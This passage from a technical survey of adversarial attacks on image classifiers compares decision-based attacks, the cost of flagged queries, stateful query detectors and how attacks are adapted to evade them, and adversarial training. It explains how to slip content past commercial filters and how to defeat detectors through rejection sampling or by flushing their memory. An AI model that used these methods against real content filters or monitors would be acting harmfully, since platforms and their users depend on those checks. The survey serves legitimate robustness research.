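| MNIST network, 0.3 | 20.9% | 62.8% | 91.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 network, 0.031 | 31.0% | 60.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50, 0.05 | 14.2% | 36.0% | 19.9% | 99.8% |
| Inception-v3, 0.05 | 21.9% | 39.9% | 23.7% | 98.9% |

Sign-OPT's 36% on ResNet-50 is consistent with the 90% in the earlier table, because the earlier test allowed 16 times as many queries and used ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05, the ℓ∞ limit, gives an ℓ2 distance of 19.4, over six times the earlier test's limit of 3.0. RayS was built for ℓ∞ and Sign-OPT was not, so this table doesn't show which attack is better in ℓ2.

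The query counts also need careful reading because they cover only successful attacks. HopSkipJump's median on ResNet-50 was 183 queries, compared with 296 for RayS, but HopSkipJump succeeded on only a fifth of the images, presumably the easiest ones.

A fairer comparison is with Square Attack, which had the same limit and budget on the same two ImageNet architectures but used confidence scores. RayS had nearly the same success rates but needed more queries, averaging 574 for ResNet-50 and 748 for Inception-v3, compared with Square Attack's 73 and 197. Hiding the scores therefore meant that attacks needed roughly four to eight times as many queries, but it did not prevent them.

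### When the scores mislead

Chen and Gu also ran RayS with up to 40,000 queries per image on five CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. These are the robust accuracies at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, where lower means a stronger attack. Both PGD attacks used 100 steps:

| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD examples | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
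| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

On the first two models, white-box attacks did slightly better than RayS, as expected. On the other three, RayS found adversarial examples that the white-box attacks had missed, and models that had looked more robust than the first two turned out to be less robust.

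Chen and Gu's explanation is that a loss can be a poor measure of how close an image is to an error when the image is not yet adversarial. A classifier may give the true label the same confidence on two images although one is much closer to an error. RayS compares distances to the boundary, so it doesn't depend on a loss. The results for Square Attack support this explanation. Square Attack uses no gradients, yet its figures are close to those of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which suggests that misleading gradients were not the only problem on these models.

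### Comparing two directions without locating the boundary

RayS runs a full binary search for every direction that passes its check, which takes about 10 queries at a precision of 0.001. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, avoided most of this. Their attacker flips two neighbouring blocks separately, which gives two candidate directions, and tests both at the same distance:

- If neither changes the label at the current distance, the attacker keeps the old direction.
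- If exactly one changes the label, that candidate wins, and the tested distance becomes the new current distance.
- If both do, the attacker tests a shorter distance, and continues until only one of them works.

The search begins at a distance of 1, the full range of pixel values. In the example, flipping the first half of (1, 1, 1, 1) leaves the label correct at this distance, and flipping the second half changes it, so the attacker can choose (1, 1, −1, −1) after two queries. The attacker then knows that the boundary in this direction is no farther than 1, but not yet that it is at 0.1.

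The method can replace a direction with a worse one, as the next pair shows. Flipping either the first or the second sign of (1, 1, −1, −1) produces a wrong label at distance 1. At 0.5, only flipping the second sign does, so the attacker adopts (1, −1, −1, −1). The boundary in this direction is at 0.14, farther away than in the direction it replaces. Wang and colleagues considered comparing the winner of each pair with the old direction but found that this doubled the number of queries for little improvement.

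If the distances to the boundary along the two candidate directions are independent and follow the same distribution, a test at the median of that distribution separates the candidates half of the time. The attacker then needs two tests on average, or four queries, because each test queries both candidates. The variant ADBA-md uses a curve fitted to measured distances, which puts the first shorter-distance test at about 73% of the current distance instead of halfway.

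The two candidates share most of their signs, so they are probably not independent. ADBA-md averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round, but this includes rounds that ended after two queries because neither candidate worked, so the average does not directly test the formula.

Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on each of six undefended ImageNet models, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates and mean queries for five of them:

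| Model | RayS | ADBA-md |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 100%, 470 queries | 100%, 198 queries |
| ResNet-50 | 98.8%, 1,244 | 99.3%, 686 |
| Inception-v3 | 98.8%, 672 | 99.7%, 418 |
| ViT-B/32 (a transformer) | 98.8%, 1,005 | 99.8%, 652 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.8%, 670 | 99.8%, 343 |

The differences between the attacks are clearer at smaller query budgets, because at 10,000 queries there is little room for improvement. After 1,000 queries, ADBA and ADBA-md had succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%.

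The RayS figures for Inception-v3 are close to those in the original paper, but the mean for ResNet-50 rose from 574 to 1,244 queries. The limit, budget and architecture are the same, but Wang and colleagues used the latest published weights, and a differently trained ResNet-50 may be harder to attack. Comparing results within one paper is therefore safer than comparing them between papers, even when the model has the same name.

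### Momentum and substitute models

In December 2025, Xu and colleagues returned to ℓ2 distances and to Sign-OPT's way of estimating the slope. They did not try to improve the estimate. Instead, their ARS-OPT uses it differently. Besides the current direction θ, the attacker keeps a second vector m, which accumulates earlier movements, and estimates the slope at a point between them:

(1 − α)θ + αm

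The estimate then updates both vectors. A variant, PARS-OPT, adds the gradients of substitute models to the random directions it tries.

For an idealised version of the attack, Xu and colleagues prove that the gap to the shortest distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex. A convex function's value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. But g depends only on the direction of θ, not its length, so it can't be convex around any point where its gradient isn't zero. In the four-pixel example, g is 0.2 at (1, 1, −1, −1) and 1.4 at (19, 19, 19, 19), but 1.02 at the midpoint, which is above the average of 0.8. The theorem may explain why momentum could help, but it gives no guarantee for an actual attack.

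The benefit of momentum alone varied by model and attack type. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 7.21 on a Swin transformer, compared with 9.90 for Sign-OPT. On Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly worse, at 9.30 compared with 8.79 for Sign-OPT. Momentum helped more in targeted attacks. With 20,000 queries, it reduced the mean distance on Swin from 19.95 to 6.96.

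Substitutes made a larger difference in untargeted attacks. PARS-OPT with two substitutes reached 3.05 on Inception-v4 and 3.23 on Swin after 10,000 queries. Prior-OPT, an earlier attack that also uses substitutes but not momentum, reached 3.12 and 4.90.

Xu and colleagues report success rates for untargeted attacks on CLIP. They counted distances below √(0.001·d), or about 12 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels:

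| Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| Prior-OPT, two substitutes | 50.1% | 73.4% |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 48.7% | 78.8% |

These rates are much lower than those of RayS and ADBA, but the newer attacks aren't necessarily weaker, because the norm and the target are different. The comparison within the table isn't entirely even either, because the last two attackers have two suitable models of their own and the first two have none.

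### Choosing where to start

RayS and ADBA start from the same direction for every image, +1 everywhere. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues choose a starting direction for each image without any queries. They use a block-wise discrete cosine transform, which describes small blocks of the image as mixtures of wave patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. They derive a distribution from the image's frequencies and the typical sensitivity of models to each frequency band, then draw a pattern from it and transform that pattern back into a direction.

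The starting direction then has irregularly shaped regions of +1 and −1. Cutting it into equal blocks would often group pixels that need opposite changes, so their effects would partly cancel, as with the reordered weights (−3, 1, −1, 2). The search therefore follows the regions of the pattern.

Liu and colleagues also set out to explain why flipping signs works at all. They treat it as an approximation of the gradient's signs, which FGSM uses directly. One theorem considers m directions drawn at random from the 2^d possible ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of them has a cosine of at least ζ with the gradient, provided that

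m ≥ ln(1/δ) · e^(Cdζ²)

for some constant C of at least 1. Even with C = 1, an even chance of a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image requires about 15 trillion directions by this bound. The bound is loose, and a normal approximation suggests that roughly 50 million would do, but no attacker has that many queries either.

The theorem also concerns independent random directions, whereas RayS changes one direction step by step. It shows that good directions exist but doesn't guarantee that RayS will find one soon. A second theorem is closer to the attack and relates the quality of the direction to the errors made in choosing which blocks to flip. The paper also gives guarantees for the starting direction and the search. In its experiments, RayS beat earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and ObjectNet, most clearly when few queries were allowed. It reportedly also evaded a detector of repeated queries.

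In a targeted attack, the starting direction matters even more, because most directions never reach the target label at any distance. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, published in September, measured how often they do. They took 5,000 images per dataset, chose a random target label for each, and formed a direction from the signs of the difference between the image and a reference image. They then checked 200 distances along it:

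| Dataset and model | Reference from another category | Reference from the target category |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

These figures include directions that reach the target at any distance up to the full pixel range, so they are not attack success rates. If attempts on ImageNet were independent, an attacker would need about 10 references from the target category to find a usable direction, compared with about 190 from other categories. But similar references tend to fail together, so GuidedRay varies them by adding noise, mixing two images of the target category or switching to another one. It screens each resulting direction with a single query, which saves queries but can miss a direction that reaches the target at a distance it did not test. Once it has a usable direction, it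 shortens the distance with the same block flips as RayS.

Yuan and colleagues compared GuidedRay with five other decision-based attacks on the three datasets, with budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries. GuidedRay had the highest success rate at every budget, including against models trained on adversarial examples. Plain RayS had far outperformed other methods in untargeted ImageNet attacks, but it did not consistently beat existing targeted attacks in these tests. Unlike untargeted RayS, GuidedRay requires at least one image that the model already assigns to the target label.

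## Probing a deployed classifier

Brendel and colleagues also tried the Boundary Attack on two of Clarifai's commercial image-recognition models, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. They chose photographs that the models identified correctly, cropped them to squares and reduced them to 100 by 100 pixels. Clarifai returned names with confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name, such as Pepsi or Verizon. The attack succeeded if the service returned a different name or none.

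Brendel and colleagues published five altered images for each Clarifai model. Some perturbations, including those for a Shell logo and an SAP logo, were about as small as those for ordinary ImageNet networks, typically changing brightness by much less than one step out of 255. Most were far larger, roughly 8 to 25 steps, and the noise was slightly noticeable in some images. The researchers concluded that the Clarifai models were harder to attack than networks such as VGG-19.

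The paper does not report how many queries the researchers sent to Clarifai. The attack averaged 1.2 million queries on ResNet-50, but the researchers ran that network themselves, so they faced no query fees or account blocks.

### What a query costs

If a service charges a fixed fee per query, the total number of queries is a good measure of what an attack costs. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that it is a poor measure for security systems, which exist to pick out bad content such as malware or pornography. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden image past a filter starts with an image that the filter blocks. Each time the filter blocks another version, the platform may slow down, suspend or close the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues call these flagged queries and define the cost of an attack as

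cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the price of any query and c_flagged is the extra price of a flagged one. Only the classifier's answer matters here. A picture of a puppy counts as flagged if the filter blocks it by mistake, and a successful adversarial example doesn't count, however bad its content.

Platforms reveal little about their filters, so Debenedetti and colleagues used the public rules of Facebook and X in 2023 to estimate how much more a flagged query harms an attacker than an unflagged one. Facebook let users put 1,000 photos in one album. It stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guess means 5 to 10. They estimated that one flagged query does as much harm to an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged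 ones.

The ratio is lower for an attacker who must finish within a day. If 2,400 posts or 10 violations use up an X account for the day, a flagged query uses up 240 times as much of the account's daily limit as an unflagged one. Over several days the ratio rises, because the attacker gets a new allowance of posts every day but presumably not of violations.

Debenedetti and colleagues then counted both kinds of query in existing attacks on ResNet-50. ImageNet has no forbidden content, so they treated each image's original label as the flagged one. These are the median numbers of queries needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 or ℓ∞ distance of 8/255:

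| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Opt, ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT, ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump, ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS, ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Even RayS would break Facebook's seven-violation rule more than 30 times for a single image.

### Fewer flagged queries, more queries in total

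An attacker using binary search to find the decision boundary among 10,000 positions on a line needs about 14 queries, about half of which are flagged. Starting at the unflagged end and moving one position at a time takes up to 10,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, given only one egg. With two eggs and 10,000 floors, a coarse search followed by a fine one needs at most about 200 drops.

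Reducing the number of flagged queries is harder in attacks such as HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, which mostly use queries to test whether one random direction is better than another. Near a flat boundary, about half of these queries are flagged. Each answer provides one bit of information, so the attacker learns about two bits per flagged query. Locating the boundary among 10,000 positions provides about 13 bits and can require only one flagged query.

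This reverses the ranking of some attacks. Opt, which measures a full distance for every direction it tries, needed 4,975 flagged queries before the new search and 686 with it, compared with 953 for HopSkipJump. The paper also adapts existing convergence theorems to show that, under smoothness assumptions, Opt's gradient estimates require fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT's by a factor of d², where d is the number of input values.

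Across all the attacks, the redesigns cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. In ℓ∞, they needed moderately more unflagged queries. To reach a distance of 8/255 on three image-classification tasks, the redesigned RayS used 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. On ImageNet, a milder version used fewer of both kinds than the original.

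Debenedetti and colleagues also tested both versions of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content. The service rated each image from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as flagged. To avoid collecting explicit pictures, they used 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had confidently marked as unsafe. The service took 8-bit images, whose values can't change by less than one brightness step. RayS normally measures distances to about a quarter of a step, so rounding erased many of its small improvements.

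The attacks reached a median distance of 32/255, four times the usual limit. Changes of this size are visible but did not hide what the images showed. The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the redesigned version needed 311, with 79 flagged. The service charged the same for every query, so the original attack was cheaper. The redesigned attack would be cheaper if a flagged query cost more than about twice as much as an unflagged one. Under a rule like Facebook's, the redesigned attack would use up 12 accounts and the original 25.

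In ℓ2, the savings cost far more. The redesigned HopSkipJump sent the fewest flagged queries of any attack in the comparison. On ImageNet, it reduced them by a factor of 1.56 but multiplied the unflagged queries by 1,419. Applied to the medians above, these factors give the following costs, with the price of an ordinary query set to 1:

| | HopSkipJump | Redesigned HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged queries | 953 | 611 |
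| Total queries | 1,752 | 1.13 million |
| Cost if a flagged query adds 1,000 | 0.95 million | 1.75 million |
| Cost if a flagged query adds 10,000 | 9.5 million | 7.2 million |

The original attack is cheaper at the lower price, and the redesigned one is cheaper at the higher price. They cost the same at a price of about 3,300, which is within the range that Debenedetti and colleagues consider realistic, so an attacker who didn't know the platform's rules well could easily pick the more expensive one. Sending 1.13 million posts from one X account would also take more than 15 months.

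### Pricing both kinds of query

In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object that these redesigned attacks treat unflagged queries as free. They estimate that the redesigned HopSkipJump sends about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. The ImageNet figures above imply fewer than 200,000 unflagged queries per 100 flagged ones, or nearly 80 accounts, but the unflagged queries would still use up most of the accounts.

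Their framework takes the price ratio c as an input. In the search for the boundary, the attacker divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c instead of in half. With c = 9, the first query is a tenth of the way from the unflagged end. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, the query has a 10% chance of being flagged. The expected cost is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for a flagged answer and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for an unflagged one, so the attacker expects to spend the same on both. With c = 1 this is an ordinary binary search, and as c grows it approaches the one-egg method. The expected cost of a search to precision τ grows at most in proportion to

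c · log(1/τ) / log(c + 1)

while binary search lacks the division by log(c + 1). At a ratio of 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much in their comparison.

Salmani and colleagues also kept HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, which Debenedetti and colleagues had replaced with Opt's. They moved the sampled points further into the unflagged region and gave the rarer flagged answers more weight in the average. The best shift depends on how much more a flagged query counts against the attacker than an unflagged one, and on the angle at which the attack meets the boundary, which the attacker can't observe and has to guess.

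At price ratios of 2 and 5, the changes made little difference to most attacks. At 100 and 1,000, the new gradient estimate alone reduced the perturbations by about 40%. With both changes and a ratio of 1,000, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance fell by about half on both networks in the comparison, for the same total cost. The new attacks also beat the HopSkipJump variant that Debenedetti and colleagues had redesigned for the case where only flagged queries count, even in that case. The variant's weakness therefore came partly from an inefficient gradient estimate, as well as from ignoring unflagged queries. The researchers chose the prices and ran these tests on ImageNet models and CLIP, and the theory assumes a nearly flat boundary.

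### Recognising an attack from its queries

An attacker typically sends hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users seldom do. In stateful detection, the operator records queries and looks for series of near-identical images. The detector doesn't have to decide whether any particular image is adversarial.

Blacklight, a detector from 2022, reduces each query to a fingerprint, which is a set of hash values (short codes) computed so that similar images share many of them. The detector compares each new fingerprint with those of earlier queries and rejects the query if the fraction of matching hash values is above a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and 50 hash values per fingerprint, it would reject a query that shares 30 with any earlier one. The operator can compare queries from all users, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading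 queries over several accounts.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran Square Attack against CIFAR-10 networks with and without the Blacklight detector, which had a memory of 50 queries. Without the detector, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials. With it, the attack succeeded in 24 trials on an ordinary network and 13 on an adversarially trained one. When Blacklight stopped the attack, it did so after an average of about 17 queries on the ordinary network and 22 on the adversarially trained one.

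The simulation differed from a real deployment in ways that could favour either side. The detector checked only one image per round of about six queries, so a detector that checked every query might react sooner. The attacker also seems to have had more freedom than in a standard test, where Square Attack left the adversarially trained network with 81.32% accuracy. That result is hard to reconcile with success in every trial of the simulation.

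A detector that keeps only a short record of past queries is vulnerable. Eykholt and colleagues simulated an attacker who sent enough unrelated images between attack steps to push the earlier steps out of the record, and almost every attack succeeded. The attacker needs extra queries to do this and has to guess how long the record is. If the guess is too low, the detector raises an alarm. The operator can keep a longer record, but this takes more storage and computation.

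The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what ordinary users send. Eykholt and colleagues found no matches among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks or 4,890 voice commands. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Blacklight rejected 31.68% of frames from YouTube videos of faces, where neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The defence may therefore suit a service that receives unrelated photographs but not one that analyses video.

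### Attacks adapted to the detector

Li and colleagues tested two similar detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, against six attacks, including the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Square Attack. Attack queries made up 1% of the traffic. On ImageNet, Blacklight caught 98% of Square Attack's queries but only 3% of the Boundary Attack's. Yet none of the six attacks succeeded against either detector in its original form, presumably because a few rejections are enough to make an attack fail if it isn't designed to handle them.

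Attackers can adapt in two published ways. In query blinding, they rotate, shift or rescale each image before sending it, which hides the similarity between queries but also makes the answers less useful. Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), published in 2023, uses the detector's rejections to learn how similar two queries may be. Li and colleagues found that OARS raised the average success rate of the six attacks to 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. A lower threshold would reject more of these queries, but also more from ordinary users.

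Their own detector, Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), analyses the whole series of queries. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is too low to be meaningful. These links join related queries into a graph, and the graph's anomaly score is the sum of the similarities along its links.

Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries, and each shares only 30% of its codes with its closest predecessor. None would reach a threshold of 0.5, but the 199 links add up to a score of about 60, while two similar holiday photographs might score 0.8. QPA uses a statistical test to pick out graphs with unusually high scores. A small neural network then examines their shape, because attack queries branch out from a series of central points, unlike chance similarities between ordinary images. Without this second stage, the false alarm rate in one test rose from zero to 5.29%.

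The table gives the averages over the attacks and datasets in the study:

| | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries caught, original attacks | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Ordinary queries rejected | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Video frames rejected | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% |
| Queries before detection | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| Attack success with query blinding | 7.8% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Attack success with OARS | 77.6% | 87.7% | 4.1% |

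QPA examines only graphs with more than 15 queries, so it is slower to react, which favours attacks that need very few. Its worst results were on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack with OARS succeeded on 20% of images, some of them within ten queries. QPA added 2 to 15 milliseconds per query, less than either of the other detectors. It clears its graphs every 24 hours to keep the record manageable. Li and colleagues argue that pausing an attack and resuming it later would not work.

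These results may overstate how well QPA would handle a new attack. The researchers trained its neural network on examples of the same six attacks they used in the tests. OARS also predates QPA and targets detectors that compare individual queries, so an attack designed to evade QPA's graph-based detection would be a harder test.

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues claimed that Blacklight had a 0% detection rate against their hard-label attack, which chooses a starting direction from the image's frequencies. This is weak evidence about other detectors, since QPA caught 99% of the Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet while Blacklight missed nearly all of them. The new attack might also evade QPA, particularly if it needs fewer than 15 queries. Even if an attacker evades a stateful detector, flagged queries can still get the account suspended. A platform that suspends accounts after seven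 violations can count them without comparing any images.

### The dispute over realistic threat models

Eykholt and colleagues ran their simulations to support a broader complaint that researchers judge attacks too leniently and defences too harshly. Researchers proposing an attack may assume free access to the model, while those proposing a defence have to protect the model without help from monitoring or account limits, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023. They worry that research on language models, whose safety filters face similar probing, will repeat the pattern.

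Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper on hospital records, in which a doctor or nurse tries to open a patient's file without triggering a detector of suspicious access by hiding the request among harmless-looking ones. The attack assumes full access to the detector, which hospital staff would be unlikely to have, and knowledge of what other people have opened. Even the weaker version assumes that the attacker knows 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of 140. This is probably too low, since doctors may open a file several times and see some of what their colleagues do, but the attack assumes more than a hundred times as many. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the detector altogether.

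The usual argument for testing against a worst-case attacker is that a weak attack can make a poor defence look good. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary if the attacker already has a working adversarial example. But they object that producing one usually takes many queries, which the operator could notice or slow down.

Documented incidents show what access attackers have had in practice. MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, and Eykholt and colleagues discuss four of its cases:

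- **Proofpoint.** This email security company attached its spam model's scores to the headers of scanned emails. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails, trained a substitute on the scores and used it to design emails that evaded the filter.
- **Kaspersky.** The company's researchers attacked their own malware detector. They assumed a cloud service that receives features of a file and returns a verdict, trained a substitute on the verdicts and produced malware samples that evaded detection.
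- **Clearview AI.** Researchers at SpiderSilk found that a misconfigured server had exposed the facial recognition company's source code and credentials. An attacker could have used these to obtain the model, but the case describes the exposure and not an evasion attack.
- **Chinese tax fraud.** In 2018, two fraudsters used photographs and a deepfake app to make lifelike images of other people's faces. A modified phone fed these images directly to a facial recognition system in place of the camera's picture. The fraudsters used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices.

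These cases partly answer the criticism that such attacks are unrealistic. Companies do leak confidence scores and even the means to obtain whole models, so attackers can have scores or full access outside the laboratory. Eykholt and colleagues instead conclude from the same cases that ordinary security measures might have prevented the unlimited queries or leaks that preceded the attacks.

The four cases can't show how common such attacks are, because researchers were behind three of them and a knowledge base contains only what someone has discovered and reported. The criminals in the fourth case, who committed fraud, apparently used trial and error instead of an optimised perturbation. Similarly, the makers of the phishing pages described earlier cropped and blurred images. The evidence for realistic access is therefore better than the evidence that criminals use the published algorithms.

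Monitoring would also have been less useful against the attack on Proofpoint than against Square Attack, because anyone may send emails, and a varied set of them needn't look like a series of near-copies. Once the substitute model is ready, the attacker can carry out the rest of the attack offline. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it open. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that training a substitute also requires examples of what the filter blocks, so an attacker who trains one on the target's answers still has to send some queries that get flagged.

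Some classifiers never return their output to the person whose input they classify. A hospital has no reason to tell staff how its detector rated their requests, and a company doesn't show intruders the output of its intrusion detector. The attacker would have to infer the label from indirect signs, such as a piece of malware no longer sending signals. Each query could then take much longer, and the inferred label might be wrong. Eykholt and colleagues say published attacks ignore these problems.

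## Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, whereas stateful detection leaves it as vulnerable as before and tries to detect attacks as they happen. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right labels for the altered inputs. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) calls this the most common and effective empirical way to make a model robust.

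### The min–max objective

In ordinary training, a developer looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training inputs small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each input's loss with the highest loss that an attacker can reach within the perturbation limit:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where y is the true label. The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimum is the developer's response to it. Others had already applied min–max objectives to adversarial training, but Mądry and colleagues solved the inner problem with PGD.

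For each batch of training inputs, one step works as follows:

1. Keep the parameters fixed and run PGD on every input from a random starting point.
2. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, using the original labels.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters and move them slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. Discard the altered inputs. When the same images come up again, attack them afresh, because the model has changed.

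In the linear example with weights (2, −1, 2) and bias −1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 changes the positive input (0.9, 0.4, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), whose score is −0.1. The gradient of the loss is −0.525 for the bias and −0.525 times the altered input for the weights. A training step with a learning rate of 0.2 changes the weights to about (2.06, −0.93, 2.02) and the bias to about −0.90. The original input's score rises from 1.4 to 1.6, and its ℓ∞ distance to the boundary grows from 0.28 to 0.32, so no perturbation within the limit now changes its label.

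An ordinary training step on the unaltered input would have increased the distance only to 0.295. The model already classifies that input fairly confidently, so the factor in the gradient is −0.198 instead of −0.525. On a deep network, a single step has much less effect than in this example, because the same parameters must also work for every other input.

### What the attack steps cost

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the parameter update. With ten attack steps, each update therefore takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar ratio when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An epoch, one pass through the training set, took 3 seconds with ordinary training and 30 seconds with PGD training.

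*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used 53 machines for what it claims is the first PGD training on ImageNet at full scale. Developers can save time by using a weaker attack. The four robust ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three PGD steps at a perturbation limit of 4/255, which takes about four times as many passes as ordinary training.

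### The variants in libraries

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, has trainers for plain PGD training and several variants, including TRADES and a fast single-step method. It also has two trainers for certified defences and one, DP-InstaHide, that mainly defends against poisoning.

TRADES comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which splits the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts. The natural error is the share that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie too close to the decision boundary. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the model mislabelled 50 before the attack and another 400 under it, so the natural error is 5%, the boundary error 40% and the robust error 45%. The TRADES loss has a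 term for each part:

L(x, y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the confidence scores on the altered input differ from those on the original. It doesn't involve the true label, so it rewards the model for giving the same answer across the permitted range, even if that answer is wrong. The attack in TRADES maximises this divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The developer chooses λ, and a higher value favours robustness over clean accuracy.

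In the linear example, confidence in the positive label falls from 0.80 on the original input to 0.475 on the altered one. The first term of the loss is 0.22 and the divergence is 0.23. With λ = 6, a common choice, the total loss is 1.58, and most of it comes from the divergence term.

On the ResNet-18 in PRBench, TRADES reached 48.99% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.34% for PGD training, but its clean accuracy was half a point lower. Both used an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255.

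Two other variants in the toolbox do better than TRADES on the RobustBench leaderboard. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the model's weights as well as its inputs during training, which favours parameters that stay robust when they change slightly. Oracle-aligned adversarial training (OAAT) is for larger perturbation limits, where a perturbation may change what a person sees in the image. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists all three methods with the WideResNet-34-10 architecture at a limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy is 53.08% for TRADES, 56.17% for AWP and 58.04% for OAAT, with clean accuracy close to 85% in each case. The developers may have used different training schedules and data augmentation, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

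### Fast training and its sudden collapse

The toolbox's fast trainer, "Fast is Better than Free", replaces PGD with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. Each update takes two forward and backward passes, less than a fifth as many as ten-step PGD training. On RobustBench, a small network that the method's developers trained this way has a robust accuracy of 43.21% and a clean accuracy of 83.34%.

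Single-step adversarial training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack used in training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The model's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

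Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. FGSM no longer found harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images. This unintended gradient obfuscation also weakened a three-step PGD attack, which put robust accuracy at 86%. A developer who checked the model with such a weak attack would have thought it was becoming more robust.

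To find out why training doesn't repair the damage, Pan gradually changed the weights from a running average of their recent values to their values at each checkpoint. On the paths to the collapsed checkpoints, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. The loss therefore gives the optimiser almost no signal to move the weights back towards the average.

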